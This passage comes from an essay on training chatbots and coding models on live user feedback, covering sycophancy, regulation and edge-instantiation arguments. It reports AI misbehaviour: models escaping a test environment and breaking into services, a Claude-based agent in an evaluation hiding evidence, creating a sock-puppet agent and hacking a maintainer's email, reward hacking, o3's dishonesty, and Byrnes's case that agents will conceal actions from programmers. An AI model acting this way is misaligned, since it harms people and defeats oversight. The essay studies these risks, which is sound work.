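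These are allegations, and they concern much more than one update. The November suits challenge OpenAI's original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They are not evidence that the thumbs signal of April 2025 caused any particular death. When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some people in crisis will talk to it shortly before they come to harm, whether or not it makes things worse, so the number of such cases cannot show that it caused the harm. The logs of individual conversations are better evidence, and courts will have to weigh them.

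Whatever the courts decide about fault, the cases concern acts that no later version of the model could reverse. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit brought by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. A better model a month later would not help someone who had already followed such a schedule.

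Users' attachment to a model can also get in the way of a correction, as it did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within about a day Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, amid further protests. Only 0.1% of users still chose it daily, but at ChatGPT's size that is several hundred thousand people.

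The users who wanted GPT-4o back were not asking for the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so that update alone can't explain their attachment. Many may simply have found GPT-4o better company than its successor. But the episode undermines the idea that a developer can always go back to an earlier state. OpenAI could keep a model it considered more sycophantic than the new one, or take it away from people who had come to depend on it, but neither choice would return those people to where they had started. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such attachment grows over time.

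### Staged releases and frozen versions

The simplest safeguard is to release a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose the chatbot that does lasting harm once per million conversations holds 100 million conversations a day, and reports of harm take a day to reach the developer. A full release causes about 100 harms before the developer can react, while a release to 1% of users causes about one. But there is a 37% chance that the 1% group will see no harm that day, in which case the developer goes ahead with the full release, unaware of the problem. Limiting the release to that group for three days cuts that chance to 5%.

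Releasing a model in stages protects less against harm that develops slowly, such as dependence. OpenAI has promised to let volunteers try some models early, but people who volunteer for tests are unlikely to be those most at risk.

Another safeguard is to freeze each version. The developer collects users' reactions, trains a new model away from the public, tests it at length, and then leaves it unchanged until the next one is ready. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, and OpenAI offers software developers fixed, dated versions of its models. Freezing means that the testers' approval applies to the model people use.

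Christiano's argument instead favours the shortest possible delay between an error and its correction. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows quick correction but leaves little time for testing. Fast correction matters more for errors that users notice and can undo, such as broken code. When errors are rare, hidden or permanent, slow testing matters more, because the next version arrives too late to help people already harmed. A company could reasonably run a fast loop for code completion and a slow one for a chatbot that people consult about their health.

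### Cutting training off from the live internet

In 2026 OpenAI decided to cut some of its training off from the outside world. The models that escaped their test environment in July broke into four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In October, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. Whatever a model does to that copy, the developer can load the original again, which is impossible with the live internet.

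OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a wider policy that divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once the public is using the model, containment is no longer possible, and the company relies more on the model's own training, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating abuse afterwards.

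The policy also speeds up corrections. In September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

None of this isolates training on user feedback from the real world. A company can train on users' ratings in a closed environment, but it still has to collect them by showing a model to real people. That model is still in training while the public uses it, so it needs the protections of the research stage, but the main one, isolation, is unavailable.

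OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. Nobody could write a new case for each version of a model updated every five hours, so the developer would have to justify the updating procedure itself, including the tests each version must pass and the conditions for stopping.

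### Rules for systems that keep learning

Medical regulators in the United States already work this way. A company that changes an approved medical device may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration. This rule suits a scanner better than software that improves with data. Since 2022 the law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and the risks. It can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan need one. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might get approval in advance to retrain it on images from new machines, as long as each version meets an agreed level of accuracy.

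The plan suits live training because it limits the total change as well as each step. The accuracy requirement and purpose stay the same across releases, which guards against small steps compounding as they did in the flattery example. However, the agency can approve such a plan only when the developer can say in advance what counts as better. An X-ray reading can usually be checked against a right answer, but people disagree about what to measure in a companion chatbot.

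Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. This would apply, for example, to a hiring tool that learns from managers' decisions on its own recommendations. Under another provision, which resembles the American plans, changes that the developer set out at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification that requires a new one.

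Both sets of rules leave out most of the systems that train on live feedback today. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, but usually not general chatbots or coding assistants. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and companies generally avoid presenting chatbots as medical devices, even though people ask chatbots about their medicines. The Act's wording also concerns bias passing from outputs to inputs. A chatbot that becomes more flattering because users like flattery may produce no biased output in that sense, so its developer could comply with the article's wording while the loop continued.

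## Whether live feedback revives the worry about edge instantiation

The American and European rules on systems that keep learning miss most live feedback loops. That gap matters little if the loops only make chatbots too flattering, but it matters a great deal if they can drift towards the extreme solutions that Yudkowsky describes. He was writing about far more capable systems. He expected edge instantiation to be much milder in weaker ones, and he thought its early forms would look easy to patch. Both Yudkowsky and someone who thinks he is wrong would therefore predict a record of mild problems that companies fixed. The cases are more useful for testing the separate steps of his argument.

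### The argument in four steps

The case that live feedback revives the worry runs like this:

1. A feedback loop searches over real outcomes, because it tries behaviour on real people and keeps what works.
2. The reward signal is a proxy, and it differs from what the developer wants.
3. The search finds the places where the two differ and moves the model towards them.
4. When the developer blocks one of these exploits, the search moves to a similar one that is still allowed.

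If all four steps hold, more capable models and longer loops should produce more extreme exploits, and these will affect customers instead of being confined to a sandbox.

The first step is only partly true. Most loops optimize for reactions that arrive within minutes and don't measure what happens to the user later. Some don't show each reply to a user during training. Meta trained its assistant on a classifier's predictions of heart reactions, and the public saw the result only in the A/B test. Meta's character chatbots learned mostly from paid annotators, and Tay may have learned nothing after launch. Cursor's loop fits the description best, since programmers' reactions to one version are used to train the next within hours.

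The second step has the most support. Facebook, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor all found that a signal they were using rewarded something they did not want. But the gap between the signal and what the company wants is usually smaller for code that users keep than for a chatbot's advice about a quarrel.

The heart experiment is the cleanest evidence for the third step, because Meta changed only the weight on hearts and the share of replies containing "bye" rose with it. The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence because OpenAI has published no comparison without the thumbs signal. Searches also miss many options. X's search missed a way to increase the time people spent there, which outside researchers found.

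### What happened after each patch

The fourth step matters most for the long run, because a developer who can fix each exploit for good has little to fear from the other three. These are the patches whose results are known:

| Patch | What followed | A neighbouring exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped counting angry reactions | Less misinformation, with activity unchanged | No sign of one |
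| Researchers filtered out lies about failed bookings | The model talked users out of booking | Yes, though it had sometimes done so before |
| Researchers filtered harmful therapy conversations | The model could still learn harm from borderline ones | Partly |
| Meta hid emoji from its reward model | Emoji use more than doubled | The same habit, copied from old logs |
| Meta stopped using models of user behaviour as a direct reward | Later releases raised engagement | No sign of one |
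| OpenAI added a sycophancy score to GPT-5's reward | Sycophantic answers fell by 69% to 75% | Unknown |
| Cursor penalised broken tool calls | Composer also learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits | Possibly, but Cursor does not link the two |
| Cursor changed the reward for edits | The editing rate became stable | No sign of one |

The only clear case comes from a laboratory experiment on a small model. The company cases are weak evidence either way, because a developer who has fixed a visible fault has little reason to look for a subtler one and even less reason to publish what they find.

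None of the companies has reported testing whether a patch still works after the system gains new options, which is the condition that matters most in Arbital's argument. In the happiness story, each fix works until the AI becomes capable of something new. Researchers could test this by applying one patch, such as the booking filter, to models of increasing size and counting how many find a way round it. Eshuijs and colleagues came close when they trained models of different sizes on simulated users, and they found that the effect of capability did not always go in the same direction.

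Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. Video recommenders and the router in GPT-5 already work a little like this, because they can choose only from existing videos or models. That limit protects people only if the company would be content for the system to favor any item on the list. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which can write any sentence.

### Extreme wording and extreme outcomes

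A bizarre reply and a bizarre state of the world are different things, and Yudkowsky's microscopic smiley faces belong to the second kind. The behaviours in these cases look less alike once the two are separated:

| Behaviour | Wording | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant asks half as many follow-up questions | Ordinary | Probably small |
| Meta's assistant answers gibberish with one goodbye after another | Extreme | Almost none |
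| GPT-4o praises a "soggy cereal cafe" | Exaggerated | None for a joke, unknown for serious plans |
| A simulated recommender makes partisans more partisan | Ordinary articles | Extreme, in simulation |
| A simulated news service ends up with almost one type of user | Ordinary articles | Extreme, in simulation |
| ChatGPT allegedly writes a schedule for cutting epilepsy medicine | Ordinary | A death, if the allegation is true |

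Extreme wording is the easier problem because people notice it. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost immediately, and anyone reading samples would spot a string of goodbyes. The last three rows are more troubling because the text looks normal and the harm is in its effect on the reader.

So far, however, the extreme outcomes come from simulations whose designers decided how users change, or from allegations that courts have yet to weigh. The epilepsy suit does not establish that training on user feedback produced the advice. Nobody has traced a real-world extreme outcome to the reward signal of a live feedback loop. Real loops have demonstrably produced only mild distortions and a few absurd replies.

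The distinction also affects which safeguards would help. Yudkowsky lists three broad ways to avoid edge instantiation: give the system every value people care about, limit how hard it optimizes, or make it avoid large effects. He points out that the third would miss solutions that satisfy a goal only technically but change little in the world, such as the goodbyes. A rule against odd wording would also be incomplete, because it would allow the medicine schedule.

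### Why a loop may stop short of the edge

Live training makes small changes to a model that already writes like a person, which offers some reassurance. Even Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI systems to be dangerous by default, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that today's language models take most of their behaviour from human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence that they are not hiding malice. He adds that this reassurance weakens as reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's abilities. Small changes can also add up across releases, so they delay drift without limiting it.

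A better reason for optimism is that approval often peaks before the extreme. In the business-plan example, the begging reply took over only because every user who saw it was assumed to approve. If 30% approved instead, no amount of optimization would make begging common, and the model would settle on flattery, which 80% like. Edge instantiation requires a score that keeps rising all the way to the extreme, as a count of smiley faces does. Many people dislike grovelling when they notice it, and the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots faded within weeks.

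That limit can fail in three ways. The score may keep rising for a minority of users, as it did with gameable users. The feedback loop may also change what people approve of, as the simulated recommenders did. Uncapped measures such as watch time may keep rising all the way to the extreme.

Developers also watch what their models do and step in when they see problems. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, Cursor noticed that Composer was putting off edits, and Meta found the problem with V12 in a seven-day test. Facebook, however, kept rewarding anger for years after its staff raised the problem, so monitoring helps only if managers are willing to act on it.

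### Reward that shapes a model without becoming its goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained on thumbs-up will not necessarily seek thumbs-up or look for ever better ways to get them. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if, when it can have only the task or the reward, it would reliably choose the reward. For example, when someone goes out for pizza with friends, the first bite releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

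Turner then imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Training strengthens its habits of recognising trash and picking it up. Later the AI learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become an agent that presses buttons, and an AI that cares about clearing trash would see that the trash would then stay put.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries every action. Under those assumptions, Turner writes, a person would cross the world to take cocaine if the reward were large enough. Real agents leave most actions untried. He also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

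The argument fits live feedback loops quite well. Turner limits it to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning. He names REINFORCE, which YouTube's recommender uses and which is related to Cursor's method. Training made Meta's assistant more likely to say goodbye without the assistant needing to want hearts.

But the goodbyes also show the limits of the reassurance, since they appeared without any model wanting anything. If Turner is right, developers need not expect the model to search for new exploits, but training will still strengthen any that turn up.

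Language models also fit one of his assumptions poorly, and he says he has not analysed what happens when a model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model has already read about ratings and rewards. If it sometimes reasons about what a user will rate highly, and the reply is rated well, training strengthens that reasoning along with the reply. The reasoning that Williams and colleagues elicited from one trained model is weak evidence that this happens.

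Byrnes uses nearly the same example as Turner but draws the opposite conclusion. People avoid addictive drugs because the values they have learned oppose addiction, and some also take naltrexone or disulfiram to change how rewarding a drug or a drink will be. Turner concludes that agents need not become obsessed with reward. Byrnes considers the case from the position of the programmer who wrote the reward and now has an agent that edits it. He argues that a model that ignores its reward signal should not reassure the programmer, who can no longer easily tell what it will try to do.

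### Rewards that come from real outcomes

If users' approval is a poor proxy, one remedy is to reward the actual consequences of an answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn this way far more than they do now. They criticise training on "prejudgement", in which a person rates an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Raters cannot reward good ideas they fail to recognise, so this method limits what a model can discover.

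They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant might learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports also count if they come after the event, such as a report of whether a cake was tasty, but an expert's judgment of the recipe does not.

By this standard, a thumbs-up for a business plan is closer to prejudgement, because it arrives before the business opens. Whether users keep the code a model writes is a better grounded signal, and problems have been less worrying in the training loops that use it than in the chatbots. This mildly supports Silver and Sutton, though coding differs from conversation in other ways.

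Silver and Sutton propose a second level of learning to prevent runaway optimization. A neural network combines grounded signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the network over time. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern could change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals, and they admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also suggest that the time needed for real-world trials, such as drug trials, may slow AI self-improvement.

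Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he thinks this plan would fail once an agent was capable enough. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could gather money and bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce or alter the user. If every mixture of signals goes wrong under strong optimization, choosing cleverly between them does not help, and he calls the set of choices a "snake pit". A short horizon would reduce the danger, since an agent asked to improve someone's fitness over the next hour would gain little from a years-long scheme. But it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

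Evidence from live feedback loops supports Byrnes on the weakest part of Silver and Sutton's plan. Its top-level signal is user satisfaction, which a model can raise by flattering users. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments believed a flattering chatbot was objective. People who believe this have no reason to signal distress, so nothing would correct the reward.

The evidence from today's systems is more favourable to Silver and Sutton. Composer's broken tool calls were a small real version of the paint shaker, and Cursor stopped them by changing the reward. Byrnes expects fixes like this to keep working for some time. In a comment under his essay, he attributes the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to a minor problem in its training. His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that such failures will return as a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because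 programmers write reward functions in code and not in natural language. Natural language is not a complete defence, however, since the booking filter was a language model with written instructions and the model it checked still found a way around it.

Grounded rewards also face the delay that Cursor has with slow defects, since it may take a year to learn whether a business plan was good. But this delay would not slow a popular chatbot much, because it can run millions of slow trials at once.

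### Whether a catastrophe would give warning

A developer might accept that feedback loops find exploits but doubt that they could reach a catastrophic one unnoticed. Training strengthens only what a model already does. Suppose a disastrous strategy takes five unusual steps, and the model takes each step independently in one of every thousand conversations. All five would occur together once in 10^15 conversations, or about once every 2,700 years for a service with a billion conversations a day.

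The strategy can become common much sooner if training rewards each step separately. Once the model takes each of the five steps half the time, the whole sequence appears in one in 32 conversations. But by then each step is frequent, so the developer has had many chances to notice it.

That reasoning assumes the developer is measuring the right habits and the steps look wrong. Cursor was throwing away the data on Composer's broken tool calls, and average approval would not reveal harm to a few gameable users. Some steps also look like good service. An AI companion that remembers a user's worries and greets them every evening is attentive, but it may also be making them dependent.

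Byrnes also objects to relying on what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", in which programmers train an agent, watch it, and switch it off and change something if it misbehaves. He thinks this will fail once agents plan well enough to treat the programmers as an obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to edit it will hide what it is doing, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. There might be warning signs before then, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but he expects developers to patch them and think they have solved the problem.

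Companies could settle much of this for current models by checking old versions and logs. Whenever a company finds a serious exploit, its staff could search earlier releases for milder forms, then compare when the first trace appeared with when anyone noticed. If serious exploits always began as milder forms that could be measured, live training would deserve more trust. An exploit that appeared at full strength between one release and the next would be a strong reason to trust it less.

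### Whether a model could skip the trial and error

The calculation above assumes that the five steps happen independently and by chance, but a model that plans takes the second step because it has taken the first. If the model also understands how its developer trains it, it might work out which behaviour would earn reward without ever making a clumsy attempt.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Cursor's Cassano made a similar observation about models in simulated environments.

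In a live loop, real conversations are also the training data, so a model has less chance to behave one way in training and another way with customers. But it may recognise the automated checks before each release as tests, and a five-hour cycle depends heavily on those checks.

Christiano also described an incident that Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Field mentions no earlier training in which such tricks had succeeded. If there was none, the agent found an extreme way to get around a person by reasoning about people, without trial and error. However,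 it was pursuing a set task rather than anyone's approval.

Christiano warns more broadly of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and no individual could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). If development continues as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He helped invent RLHF, and Field reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton now describe it as a temporary band-aid because it gives a system an incentive to score well but does not teach it to help. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

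This is serious support for the worry about optimizing proxies, and it comes from Christiano, who once told Yudkowsky that reasonable people would avoid hopeless designs. But it is little evidence about live feedback in particular, since Christiano also argued to Patel that humans might be unable to control a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

Offline training could supply the dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects skills that models learn on small, checkable research tasks to transfer fairly well to harder research (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast interview, August 2026). If planning transfers in the same way, models could learn it before live training begins. Live training would then put an already capable model in contact with the public and reward it for pleasing them.

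Turner's distinction still applies, since a model may know how to earn reward without trying to. Researchers could test whether it is trying by accurately telling one copy of the model how its reward works, for example that a failed task with a broken tool call carries no penalty. They could give another copy a false description and train neither any further. If each copy's behaviour followed its description, the models would be using their understanding to pursue reward. If a model made broken tool calls to avoid penalties only after training had rewarded this, it would still be learning by trial and error. Repeating the test on larger models would show whether the result changes with capability.

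### Whether the model, the training or the company does the optimizing

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that does the maximizing itself. In a live feedback loop, the model may not be pursuing any goal, and the training process increases a metric without understanding what it measures. The company chooses the metric, understands the market and plans years ahead.

Restraining only one stage of optimization may not be enough. Yudkowsky argues that a system that accepts any good-enough plan can still choose an extreme one if one of its parts maximizes something, such as a part that proposes plans and tries to save disk space. OpenAI's April update went through three such stages: training, the engineers' choice of candidates and the A/B test. A strong KL penalty would have restrained only training.

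The company is also the most likely source of the patient, informed search that training on short-term reactions lacks. OpenAI's managers set ChatGPT's growth targets, and Facebook's kept the extra weight on anger. Arbital treats people's response to laws as partial evidence for the nearest unblocked strategy, because when a ban ends a profitable practice, people often switch to a close substitute that barely satisfies the letter of the law. New York's ban on certain chatbot behaviour towards minors will test whether AI companies do the same. Competition adds to the pressure. Gibbs reports that Christiano fears a "race to the bottom" in which each developer carries on because another would do so anyway.

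But a company, unlike a pure maximizer, can also decide to stop optimizing when its staff object, its customers complain or its lawyers worry. OpenAI withdrew a model that had won its A/B test, and Meta dropped a kind of reward after one bad release. If the company is the optimizer that matters most, rules about what it may measure and reward could do more than technical limits on training.

A company could test whether flattery comes from the training process or from its own choice of which versions to release. It would train two branches on the same user signal for several months. In one branch it would always release the candidate with the most return visits, and in the other it would pick at random among candidates that passed its safety checks. If both branches became equally flattering, the training process would be responsible, but if only the first did, the cause would be the company's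 choice of versions.

To test the model itself, researchers would need a version of Turner's choice between reward and task. They could let the model choose between doing a job well when nobody will rate the result and getting a good rating for leaving the job undone. If it reliably chose the rating across many kinds of task, it would have become an optimizer itself, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply to it much more directly.
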